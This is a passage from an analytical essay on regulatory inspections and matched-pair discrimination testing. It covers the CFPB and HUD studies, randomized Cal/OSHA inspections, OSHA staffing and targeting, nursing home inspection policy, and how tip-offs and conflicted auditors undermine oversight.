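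The CFPB used one-sided tests, which count only gaps in the direction the researchers expected. The researchers had chosen this method in advance and had earlier research to justify it. With the more common two-sided test, the p-values would roughly double, and only one of the four significant results, the one about other products, would stay below 0.05.

The 100 visits also came from only 18 testers, one of whom took part in 13 tests. An unusually charming white tester could have improved the white results in many pairs, yet the study's statistics treat those pairs as separate evidence. In 44 percent of the pairs, the two testers met different employees, so some differences in treatment may come from differences between bankers. Those could still reflect discrimination, because a branch can discriminate by sending Black customers to less helpful staff.

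### How easily a small study can change its answer

The simplest way to analyse matched pairs is the sign test, which counts how often each group gets better treatment. In an invented study, 50 pairs of testers who differ in race visit 50 banks to see whether the banker offers an application form. In 34 pairs, both testers get a form or neither does. These pairs can't show which group the banks favour, so only the other 16 count. If race made no difference, either tester would be equally likely to be the one who got the form in each of those 16 pairs.

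Suppose the white tester gets the form in 12 of these pairs and the Black tester in 4. Of the 65,536 equally likely sequences of 16 coin tosses, 2,517 have at least 12 heads. Doubling that number to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 5,034 / 65,536, or 0.077. If one of the 4 pairs had favoured the white tester instead, the split would be 13 to 3 and the p-value would be 0.021, so the behaviour of one banker at one branch could determine whether the study finds statistically significant discrimination at the usual 0.05 threshold.

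A result of 12 to 4 is not evidence that the banks were fair. Suppose that whenever a banker treats the pair differently, the true odds are three to one in favour of the white tester. A study with 16 pairs treated differently would get a split of 13 to 3 or stronger only about 40 percent of the time, so it would miss this considerable bias more often than not. To have an 80 percent chance of finding it, the researchers would need somewhat more than 100 pairs in total, including those treated alike. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 48 to 16 and the p-value less than 0.001.

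On the CFPB's score for encouraging actions, the white tester did better in 21 pairs and the Black tester in 15, with 14 ties. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.4. When testers rated how encouraged they felt, the split was even closer, at 18 to 16. The averages differed mainly because the gaps that favoured white testers were larger. The sign test ignores the size of a gap, so it can miss a real difference of this kind, but the split shows that a few very unequal visits had a lot of influence on the averages.

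The CFPB also counted results by survey question instead of by pair. Of 62 relevant questions, 48 showed some difference in favour of white testers, 10 showed some difference in favour of Black testers and 4 showed none. The researchers reported a p-value below 0.001. That calculation treats the questions as independent, but one unpleasant banker could lower a tester's answers on friendliness, patience and helpfulness together. The pattern is evidence that Black testers received worse treatment, but the p-value overstates the strength of that evidence.

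The researchers calculated that their study could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 to 20 percentage points or more. They also warned against applying the results to the whole country or to any one bank, since most banks had only one or two pairs of visits. The study would do little to help a regulator decide which of the 23 banks to investigate.

### Eight thousand pairs looking for a home

HUD has tested the housing market roughly once a decade since 1977. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 8,000 matched-pair tests in 28 metropolitan areas. One tester in each pair was white and the other was Black, Hispanic or Asian. Both asked about a home chosen at random from recent advertisements and claimed an income that clearly qualified them for it.

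Agents rarely refused to meet anybody, and they nearly always told both testers about at least one home. They told the white testers about more homes, though, and showed them more:

| Testers | Fewer homes agents told them about than white testers | Fewer homes agents showed them than white testers |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
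| Black buyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |

There was no statistically significant difference for Hispanic buyers. A Black buyer would probably not notice any of the discrimination these figures measure, because an agent can be friendly while showing five houses and not mentioning a sixth.

Researchers can count unequal treatment in two ways. The *gross measure* is the share of tests in which the agent treated the white tester better. The *net measure* subtracts the share in which the agent treated the other tester better. In HUD's 1989 study, which Ross describes, 17.2 percent of the tests with Black renters had agents telling only the white tester that the advertised apartment was available. The net measure was 5.5 percent, so agents must have told only the Black tester in about 11.7 percent of tests. Much of the gross figure was therefore probably due to chance,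 such as one agent happening not to know about a vacancy.

The net measure can be too low if agents sometimes discriminate against white testers. For example, an agent might hide an apartment in a mostly Black neighbourhood from a white customer. The net measure subtracts such tests from those that favoured the white tester, even though the agent acted on race in both. Ross suggests sending two white testers and one Black tester to the same agent. Any difference in how the agent treats the two white testers can't be due to race, so it shows how much treatment varies by chance. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) describes a pilot study that sent such groups to agents in 2002. It found no evidence that the net measure was too low, but it covered only two sites.

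The 2012 study has far more statistical power than the CFPB's, but mainly for national estimates. In 16 of the 28 areas, HUD ran fewer than 50 tests for any one minority group in either the rental or the sales market. Turner and colleagues found no substantial differences between areas, but with so few tests they could easily have missed moderate ones. The study also covers only homes that agents advertised and only the early part of the search, before anyone signs a lease or applies for a mortgage.

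### Sending applications instead of people

In a correspondence study, researchers write to employers or landlords as invented applicants and vary the name to suggest a different race or sex. This costs much less than training people and sending them to branches, and it removes differences in how testers dress or speak. Researchers can also assign the name at random, which they can't do with a real tester's race.

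The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent about 5,000 CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago, and applicants with distinctively white names got about 50 percent more calls back than those with distinctively Black names. A name can also suggest how rich or educated an applicant's parents were, so the gap may not be due to race alone.

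Bertrand and Mullainathan could show that discrimination was common among the employers they contacted, but not which employers were responsible. To judge a single company, researchers have to apply to it many times. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers, an average of about 770 each. By comparison, the CFPB sent about two pairs to each bank.

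Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of an employer getting in touch by 2.1 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of this gap across companies was 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation worse than average would have a gap of 4 points, and one that much better would have almost none. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A regulator that could identify those companies could concentrate on them.

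With so many companies, a few will look biased by chance. Kline and colleagues therefore limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of mistakes among the companies they identified, to 5 percent. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, of which about one is likely to be a mistake. Some of the other 85 may also discriminate, but too little for even this study to detect.

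The same experiment shows why an average can be misleading. According to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, companies overall showed no significant gap between men and women. But some contacted more women and others more men. A regulator who looked only at the average would have missed that sex affected an applicant's chances at particular companies.

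Researchers who send written applications see only the first reply, so they learn whether an employer offered an interview but not what happened at it. The CFPB decided against written applications because small business owners usually talk to a banker before they apply. In one test, a banker told the Black tester that he couldn't answer many of the tester's questions, but brought in his manager to help the white tester. A written application would not have revealed this difference. Visits are better at showing how staff discriminate, though written tests are better at measuring how often discrimination happens at the first step.

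### Differences that researchers cannot see

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised matched-pair tests in 1993, in a review of tests that sent young men to apply for jobs. Researchers can match testers on age, education and height, but employers may notice other differences, such as confidence. If the white testers happen to be more confident, employers may prefer them for that reason, and researchers will mistake this for racial discrimination. If the Black testers are more confident, their advantage can hide discrimination.

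Heckman and Siegelman also showed that a gap can appear even if the two groups are equally impressive on average. Suppose employers offer a job to anyone who makes an impression worth at least 70 points. Both groups average 60, but the standard deviation is 10 points among white testers and 5 among Black testers. About 16 percent of the white testers and 2 percent of the Black testers will reach 70, even though employers apply the same standard to everyone. If the researchers give all the testers better qualifications, so that both groups average 80, about 84 percent of the white testers and 98 percent of the Black testers will reach 70, and the same employers will appear to favour Black applicants.

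Written applications solve the problem of confident testers, but not the problem of different spreads. An employer who reads two identical CVs may believe that white applicants vary more in ways a CV does not show. If the CVs are weak, the white applicant then seems more likely to be exceptional and worth interviewing. This employer is still using race to judge individuals, which most people would call discrimination. But the size and even the direction of the measured gap would depend on how strong the researchers made the CVs.

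David Neumark, another economist, proposed a solution in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). Researchers can send CVs of different quality and measure how strongly employers respond to better ones. In the example with weak testers, adding 5 points moves the white average half a standard deviation closer to the threshold and the Black average a whole one. Comparing how strongly employers respond to the same improvement in each group shows how much the spreads differ, so researchers can correct the gap. Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's CVs, which varied in quality, and still found discrimination against Black applicants.

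His method assumes that employers value the same qualification equally in both groups. If they give less weight to a Black applicant's certificate, perhaps because they distrust the college, the correction will be wrong. Still, this assumption seems more reasonable than equal spreads, and researchers can partly check it by comparing several qualifications.

The CFPB could not have used this correction because it made all its testers well qualified. It cites research in which less qualified testers met more discrimination, and concludes that its own results probably understate the average. That may be right, but by Heckman and Siegelman's argument, different spreads could also make the gap change with testers' qualifications. Tests with both strong and borderline applicants would help separate the two explanations.

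Some researchers have checked directly whether testers differ in ways that matter. Ross reports that Heckman and Siegelman's own checks gave mixed results for employment tests, while later checks of housing tests found no sign of such differences. Turner and colleagues asked people to guess each tester's race from their name, voice and photograph. Agents discriminated more against Black and Asian testers whose race was easy to identify than against those who might have passed as white. This suggests that agents were reacting to perceived race, although testers who were easier to identify may have differed in other ways, such as accent.

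These objections matter least for tests of simple requests. An employer can legitimately consider an applicant's confidence, but a letting agent doesn't need to assess somebody's personality to say whether an apartment is vacant.

### Whether testers can sue

Testers don't intend to rent the apartment or take out the loan, so a defendant can argue that discrimination did them no harm. American courts require people who sue to show that they suffered an injury, a rule known as *standing*. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester in Virginia had been told that no apartments were available, while a white tester was told of vacancies. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The Black tester could therefore sue even if she had expected the agent to lie and never wanted an apartment. The white tester could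 not sue on the same ground, because the agent had told him the truth.

This ruling depends on the wording of the Fair Housing Act, so it does not automatically protect testers in other fields. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court did not decide whether a disabled woman could sue hotels she had no plans to visit over missing accessibility information on their websites. It dismissed the case because she had already withdrawn her claims. Testers have also started to examine automated services, including an AI leasing assistant.

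Government agencies can use testers' evidence whether or not the testers themselves have standing to sue. The CFPB and the Department of Justice used such evidence in a 2016 case against BancorpSouth, an American bank. But by November 2024, neither agency had used matched pairs to bring a case about small business lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination by lenders.

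Private fair housing organisations carry out many of the tests in the United States, and HUD has long helped to pay for them. A tester's right to sue is of limited use without money to organise the tests. In February 2025, HUD cancelled dozens of its grants to these organisations, and several of them sued.

The CFPB also proposed new rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in November 2025. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group that runs matched-pair tests, asked the regulator to withdraw them (NCRC, 2025). One proposal would end liability for *disparate impact*, a policy that applies to everyone but harms one group more without a good business reason. For example, a bank might refuse to lend to any business less than three years old when Black owners tend to have newer businesses. Both testers in a matched pair would get the same answer from the bank, so the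 test would find nothing. Ending this kind of liability would therefore have little effect on cases that rely on matched pairs.

Another proposal matters more for such tests because it concerns how lenders treat people before they apply. According to NCRC, under the proposal a lender would break the rule against discouraging applicants only by saying or writing something it knows would make them expect a refusal or worse terms. A banker who tells only Black customers that their businesses are too small might still break that rule, but one who expresses interest in applications from white customers and says nothing to Black customers probably would not. Matched-pair tests are one of the few ways to detect this second kind of unequal treatment.

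## What inspections achieve, what they cost and who gets inspected

A surprise visit or a matched-pair test can show that a business is doing something wrong, but not whether such visits make workers or customers safer. That is difficult to measure because regulators tend to send inspectors where something bad has already happened. Suppose a factory that averages five injuries a year has nine one year and is inspected as a result. Injuries would probably fall the next year even without the inspection, so comparing the two years would overstate the inspection's effect.

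### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. Allowing for the margin of error, the reductions could be from about 2 to 18 percent for injuries and from 8 to 51 percent for costs, so the study is stronger evidence that inspections help than of the size of the effect.

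The researchers counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injured workers' treatment and lost wages, rather than the injury logs that employers must keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and tell employers to keep them properly, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real ones fall. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the study, said that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. Many injured workers never claim compensation, but that would distort the comparison only if inspections changed how likely injured workers were to claim.

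The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. American nursing homes, by contrast, drop most of their extra effort within about 20 weeks of an inspection. One possible reason is that a guard bolted to a factory saw stays there after the inspector leaves, while a nursing home can cancel an extra shift the following week.

The study's title says "no detectable job loss", and its evidence is stronger for jobs than for sales. Employment grew 2.7 percent more at the inspected firms, with a margin of error from 0.5 percent less to 5.8 percent more, which rules out all but a very small loss. For sales, the margin runs from 8.4 percent less to 8.8 percent more, so inspections could have reduced sales a fair amount without the study detecting it. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that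 could easily be due to chance.

Levine told Congress that he and his colleagues had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial. The Department of Labor's review of the study was more cautious and rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn at random but did not have the full list it had drawn them from, so they built a comparison group by matching each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms to visit, so the comparison group may include firms that Cal/OSHA chose but inspectors skipped.

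This could bias the result, for example if inspectors skipped firms where injuries were already rising. The two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, so a large bias is unlikely. The study covers only randomly assigned Cal/OSHA inspections of single-site firms with at least ten employees. An inspector responding to a worker's complaint may find more to correct, or may deal with the complaint and look at little else.

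### Effects on places that nobody visits

Inspections may also influence firms that haven't been inspected but fear they will be. The Californian study can't measure this, because the comparison firms faced the same threat of inspection. Matthew Johnson, one of its three researchers, later studied how news of one inspection affects other employers. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with large fines, generally those above about $40,000. An employer fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second would get a press release.

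In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared workplaces near employers on either side of this threshold. After OSHA issued a press release about an employer, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would. His evidence suggests that employers mainly worried about how their own workers would react. Press releases can't replace inspections, though, because OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds a serious violation.

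Restaurant grades also publicise inspection results, but the evidence that they prevent illness has become much weaker. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display letter grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. Researchers and officials often cited this result as proof that disclosure works.

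Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced its grades, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

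This is a strong reason to reject the 20 percent estimate. Grades could still have a small effect, which would be hard to detect in hospital records. Los Angeles inspected its restaurants both before and after 1998, so the dispute is only about what customers gain from seeing the result on the door, not whether inspections are useful.

### How many inspectors there are

Published counts of American workplace inspectors differ by more than 200. The Labor Department's inspector general reported a fall from 846 federal inspectors in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, as Barab (2026), a former deputy head of OSHA, recounts. OSHA's own counts appear in Business Insurance's *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, gives a lower figure in its 2026 report on deaths at work, according to EHS Today's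 *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. In date order, the counts look much more consistent:

| Date | Federal inspectors | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 892 | OSHA |
| September 2023 | 878 | OSHA |
| February 2024 | 846 | Inspector general |
| September 2024 | 812 | OSHA |
| June 2025 | 736 | Inspector general |
| September 2025 | 629 | OSHA |
| Report of April 2026 | 618 | AFL-CIO |

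Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be a matter of timing. OSHA lost more than a fifth of its inspectors in the year to September 2025. A hiring freeze contributed to the decline, and in February 2026 OSHA's head, David Keeling, said he wanted to start filling 180 vacancies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026).

Other figures include state inspectors, since many states run their own safety agencies. The AFL-CIO counts 1,033 state inspectors, which brings the combined federal and state total to 1,651. OSHA expects about 1,720 inspectors in 2026, but that figure also includes state staff, so it is not comparable with the federal count alone. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* puts the number of workplaces they have to cover at more than 8 million, while the AFL-CIO puts it at 12 million.

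The AFL-CIO calculates that federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit each workplace once, up from 84 years in 1991. The new figure is consistent with about 30,000 inspections a year among 5.8 million workplaces, roughly half of the national total. State agencies are responsible for the rest. At that rate, an average workplace has about a 0.5 percent chance of being inspected in a given year and about a 5 percent chance over ten years. If OSHA chose workplaces at random every year, 37 percent would still not have been inspected after 191 years, while others would have been inspected several times.

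Fines can do little to deter an employer at these odds. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in the 2025 fiscal year. Even if an inspector were certain to find the violation, the expected cost of not fixing it would be $4,678 divided by 191, or about $24 a year. A manager who cared only about the fine would not pay $100 a year to remove the danger. Managers may fear bad publicity more than a fine, which may be why press releases seem to have such a large effect.

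A workplace's chance of inspection can differ greatly from the average because OSHA concentrates on dangerous work. About half of its inspections take place in construction. If, for example, OSHA made 30,000 visits a year and half went to the 300,000 most dangerous workplaces, each of those would have a 5 percent chance of a visit that year. Each of the other 5.5 million would have a chance of less than 0.3 percent. A roofing contractor can therefore expect inspections more often than the average of once every 191 years, and an office manager less often.

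OSHA planned 20,855 inspections for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to its 2027 budget request. If the number of workplaces stayed the same, the average time between inspections of a workplace would lengthen to about 277 years.

Nursing homes are inspected about once a year, far more often than other workplaces. Some other regulators have fallen behind schedule. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects care homes, hospitals and other health services in England, carried out fewer than half as many inspections in 2023–24 as before the pandemic. Penny Dash (2024), who reviewed the commission for the government, also found that about one in five of the services the commission could rate had never received a rating. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must by law inspect high-risk food factories at least every three years and others at least every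 five. GAO found in January 2025 that the agency had not met its inspection targets since 2018.

### The cost of a visit

OSHA had $243 million for enforcement in the 2025 fiscal year and carried out just over 30,000 inspections, or about $8,000 per inspection. The visits cost less than this, because the money also pays for phone inquiries, legal work and offices. Inspectors completed about 42 inspections each, based on the average of staff numbers at the start and end of the year. For 2026, OSHA had the same budget but planned almost a third fewer inspections, which would raise the average cost to about $11,700.

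A nursing home inspection takes up to five people an average of 4.9 days, or as many as 24 working days in total. At an assumed $500 per working day for pay and expenses, that costs up to about $12,000. A mystery shopping visit cost the three retail chains described earlier €25 to €50. A regulator could buy more than a hundred such visits for the price of one OSHA inspection, but they would cover only what customers see.

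The estimated savings exceed the $8,000 cost on either of two measures. Firms in the Californian study had average workers' compensation costs of $25,253 a year, so a 26 percent reduction saves $6,566 a year, or about $33,000 over five years. If costs instead fell by 9.4 percent, in line with injuries, the five-year saving would be about $12,000. The injury estimate has a narrower margin of error. Neither figure subtracts what employers spent on making their workplaces safer, and the savings come from an earlier period in California, while the $8,000 is a recent federal cost.

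Levine gave Congress a much higher estimate of the savings, $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection, by adding indirect costs such as lost production and training for replacement workers. That estimate relies on executives' impressions rather than measurements: 56 percent of business executives surveyed said that each dollar of direct costs brought two to five dollars of indirect ones. Levine also estimated that all American workplace inspections could save industry $9 billion to $18 billion a year if they worked as well as the ones he studied. But about half of those inspections follow complaints or accidents, which his study did not cover.

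### Complaints, plans and predictions

A regulator with so few visits has to decide carefully where to send them. It can draw sites at random, respond when somebody reports a problem, or use *risk-based selection*, which means choosing sites from data that predict where faults are likely. OSHA calls an inspection "programmed" if it planned the visit itself and "unprogrammed" if it was responding to an event, such as a complaint or a death. The table combines OSHA's enforcement summary with the estimates in its budget request for 2027:

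| Fiscal year | All inspections | Programmed | Unprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34,625 | 17,170 | 17,455 |
| 2025 | 30,273 | 13,962 | 16,311 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 22,040 | 4,400 to 6,600 | 15,400 to 17,600 |

OSHA expects to respond to about as many events in 2027 as it did in 2025, so almost all of the reduction would come from the inspections it plans itself, which would fall by more than half. Losing staff predictably has this effect, because a regulator can hardly ignore a death or a worker's report of imminent danger, but it can skip a factory where nothing has happened yet without anyone noticing.

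Complaints are useful because workers see a site every day, while an inspector may never have been there. But somebody has to recognise the danger and be willing to report it. A nursing home resident with dementia may be unable to complain. In an AFL-CIO press release that Georgetown University reposted in 2026, secretary-treasurer Fred Redmond said some workers fear losing their work permits if they report a danger. Some of the most dangerous workplaces may therefore generate few complaints.

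Most complaints to OSHA don't lead to a visit. It responded to 30,887 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year but carried out only 6,664 complaint inspections. It handled most of the rest by phone or fax, asking the employer to look into the problem and reply in writing with its findings. OSHA treats most reports of severe injuries similarly. It expects to inspect after about a quarter of them and to rely on the employer's own investigation for the others. This saves many visits, but it means that OSHA often responds to a warning by asking the employer for another self-report.

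Risk-based selection can make programmed inspections more productive. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose some of them at random for inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction, close to the Californian result. The researchers used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries, and concluded that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of visits.

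An invented example shows why the choice of which workplace to inspect can matter so much. A workshop with 20 employees has 4 injuries in a year, a rate of 20 per 100 workers. A warehouse with 1,000 employees has 80, or only 8 per 100. An inspection that reduces injuries by 9 percent would prevent about 7 a year at the warehouse but fewer than one every two years at the workshop. The workshop's high rate may also be due to chance, since two fewer injuries would have halved it.

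Sending every inspector to the warehouses would prevent the most injuries, but it would leave the people at greatest individual risk without inspections. A regulator might reasonably accept fewer prevented injuries to avoid that. The larger warehouse also takes longer to inspect, which reduces its advantage.

Food inspectors in England have long used a simpler kind of risk-based selection. Councils score each business on factors such as the type of food it handles, how many people it serves and its past compliance. Under the traditional schedule, inspectors visit the riskiest businesses at least every six months and fairly low-risk ones every two years. For the lowest-risk group, councils can replace some visits with other checks, such as a questionnaire. This seems a sensible use of inspectors' time, because a small shop that sells wrapped sweets is unlikely to make anyone ill, but a shop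 may have started making riskier food, such as sandwiches, since its last visit.

Keeling told Bloomberg Law that OSHA does not do enough with predictive analytics, and the agency's 2027 budget request includes $6.5 million more for artificial intelligence and data analysis. Better software will not help much if the data don't distinguish dangerous businesses from safe ones, as with workshops that cut engineered stone for kitchen worktops. The dust can be more than 80 percent silica, compared with up to 30 percent for quarried stone, and breathing it can cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease. California had confirmed 432 cases linked to engineered stone by November 2025, including at least 25 deaths.

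These workshops share an industry code with businesses that cut natural stone, and some have only one to three employees. A program that ranks businesses by industry code and past injuries would have trouble finding them, especially because silicosis takes years to develop and may not appear in the records until long after the worker has left.

### Shorter inspections for nursing homes that look safe

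In July 2026 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced that about 12 percent of nursing homes, which it considers lower-risk, would receive a shorter annual inspection from 8 September. Inspectors will carry out fewer checks and examine the care of fewer residents. According to the Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), a residents' advocacy group that opposes the plan, CMS says this will give state agencies more time to investigate complaints and catch up on overdue inspections.

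CMS has a reasonable case in principle, because inspectors could spend the time saved at good homes in dangerous ones. But even if the shorter inspection took half as long as the full one, using it for 12 percent of homes would save only about 6 percent of the time that inspectors spend on annual inspections.

A smaller sample of residents also makes faults harder to find. In a hypothetical home with 100 residents, staff are failing to prevent pressure sores in 10 of them. If inspectors choose 20 residents at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of missing all 10 affected residents. If they choose only 10, the chance is about 33 percent. The shorter inspection may produce a cleaner report, which could help the home qualify as lower-risk again the next year.

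The Long Term Care Community Coalition's main objection is that CMS can't reliably tell which homes are safe. State inspectors miss faults or record them as less serious than they are, so a good inspection history may only mean that a home had lenient inspectors. The group also points out that a home can change quickly. If a new owner cut the number of nurses, residents could be harmed long before the effect appeared in published data.

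The coalition also objects that CMS will put a gold trophy on these homes' Care Compare pages. Families would probably take the trophy as a sign of good care, but the coalition argues that they should treat it as a warning that nobody has inspected the home thoroughly. That goes too far if the selection has any value, though families would want to know that a home with a trophy had received a shorter inspection.

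The group says that CMS's quality measures are unreliable, but it also urges CMS to use data on staffing, falls and pressure ulcers to direct inspectors. Both positions can hold if the data are better at identifying bad homes than good ones, as an older report that the group quotes concluded. A home has no reason to invent falls, so a high reported rate probably indicates real problems. A low rate could mean that few residents fell or that staff left falls off the forms, as they often did at the homes with the lowest published rates.

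It would therefore be safer for CMS to use self-reported data to decide which homes need extra inspections than to decide which can have shorter ones. This would not free any inspectors to handle complaints, so CMS would need to find that time elsewhere. The policy of shorter inspections is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to know what they miss.

### Checking the selection with random visits

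Employers' injury reports have the same weakness as the fall data. American employers reported nearly 3.1 million injuries and illnesses for 2024, while the AFL-CIO estimates the true number in private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million. If OSHA targets workplaces with high reported rates, an employer can reduce its chance of an inspection by improving safety or by recording fewer of its injuries. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's study of targeting also relied on self-reported injuries, so its estimates could be biased towards inspecting honest firms rather than firms that hide injuries.

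OSHA also exempts employers in its Voluntary Protection Program from programmed inspections. OSHA has pointed out that members' injury rates are far below their industry average. Levine told Congress that this was not convincing evidence that the programme improves safety, because an employer needs a below-average rate to join and stay in. That requirement also gives members a reason not to record an injury that would push them over the limit.

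A regulator can find out how much its data miss by making some of its visits at random. In an invented example, a regulator oversees 10,000 workplaces and can visit 1,000 a year. Of the 10,000, 2,000 have a serious hazard. Of those hazardous workplaces, 1,200 report their injuries honestly and appear on a list of 2,000 high-risk workplaces. The other 800 hide their injuries and are among the 8,000 that look safe. For simplicity, inspectors find every hazard and never raise a false alarm.

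If all 1,000 visits go to workplaces on the list, inspectors find about 600 serious hazards, but they never discover the 800 hazardous workplaces that look safe. The regulator may even become more confident in its data each year, because its inspectors find a hazard on most visits and only visit workplaces where the data predicted one.

Suppose the regulator instead makes 900 visits to workplaces on the list and 100 to workplaces chosen at random from the 8,000. It can expect to find 540 hazards on the list and 10 elsewhere, 50 fewer in total than before. In return, it learns that about 10 percent of the supposedly safe workplaces are hazardous. With only 100 visits the estimate is rough, with a margin of error that runs from about 4 to 16 percent, but even 4 percent would mean that more than 300 hazardous workplaces were missing from the list.

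The random visits also give employers who hide injuries a reason to worry about being inspected. In the example, their yearly chance of an inspection rises from zero to 1.25 percent, which is small but more than twice the average chance of an OSHA inspection. After several years, the regulator might have enough cases to see what the hidden hazards have in common. If many were at firms that use temporary workers, for instance, it could add the use of temporary workers to its selection rule.

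Inspectors on a random visit can also check the reports directly, for example by comparing the employer's injury log with insurance claims. This check matters because real inspectors, unlike those in the example, miss some hazards and raise some false alarms.

CMS could test its new policy in the same way. There are roughly 15,000 nursing homes in the United States, so about 1,800 would qualify for the shorter inspection. Each year, CMS could give the full inspection to 180 of them, chosen at random. If inspectors found serious faults in 5 percent of those 180, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, precise enough to show whether the qualifying homes are much safer than average. The test would use only a tenth of the time that CMS hopes to save.

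## How inspections and covert tests are defeated

A regulator can choose a site at random and still learn little from the visit. Somebody may warn the staff, the inspector may see a fault and leave it out of the report, or the business may recognise a covert tester and treat them differently from other customers. Inspectors also miss faults by mistake, but in those three cases someone wants the fault to stay hidden.

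### Tip-offs

In the United States, it is a crime to warn an employer about a federal workplace safety inspection without permission, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections* lists four exceptions. Inspectors may give notice if workers are in immediate danger, so that the employer can act at once. They may also give it if the inspection has to happen after hours or needs special preparation, or if people they need would otherwise be absent. The last is much broader and covers any case in which OSHA's area director thinks notice would make the inspection more thorough.

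The area director must normally approve the notice, which can't be longer than 24 hours except in an emergency or other unusual circumstances. The employer must also tell the workers' representative, if there is one, so managers aren't the only people who know. But 24 hours is still long enough to clear a blocked fire exit, and judging by the Las Vegas restaurants, a much shorter warning can reduce the number of faults inspectors find.

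It is hard to tell how well the ban works, because the person who leaks a date and the manager who benefits both have reason to keep quiet. A regulator could test for leaks by giving inspectors the address the day before for a random half of visits, and only on the morning of the visit for the rest. If the first group of sites consistently looked cleaner, somebody was probably warning them. Holding back all addresses until the morning would then be an easy remedy, though whoever draws up the schedule could still leak them.

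### Auditors who depend on the factories they check

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must have an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements.

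*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't look for a lenient one. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever the auditor reported.

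Engineers from independent colleges then did *back-checks*, second visits to test whether the first report was right. They arrived without notice, usually within a couple of weeks, and checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

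Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups. The first two rows cover dust from boilers, and the others cover all the pollutants.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
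| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
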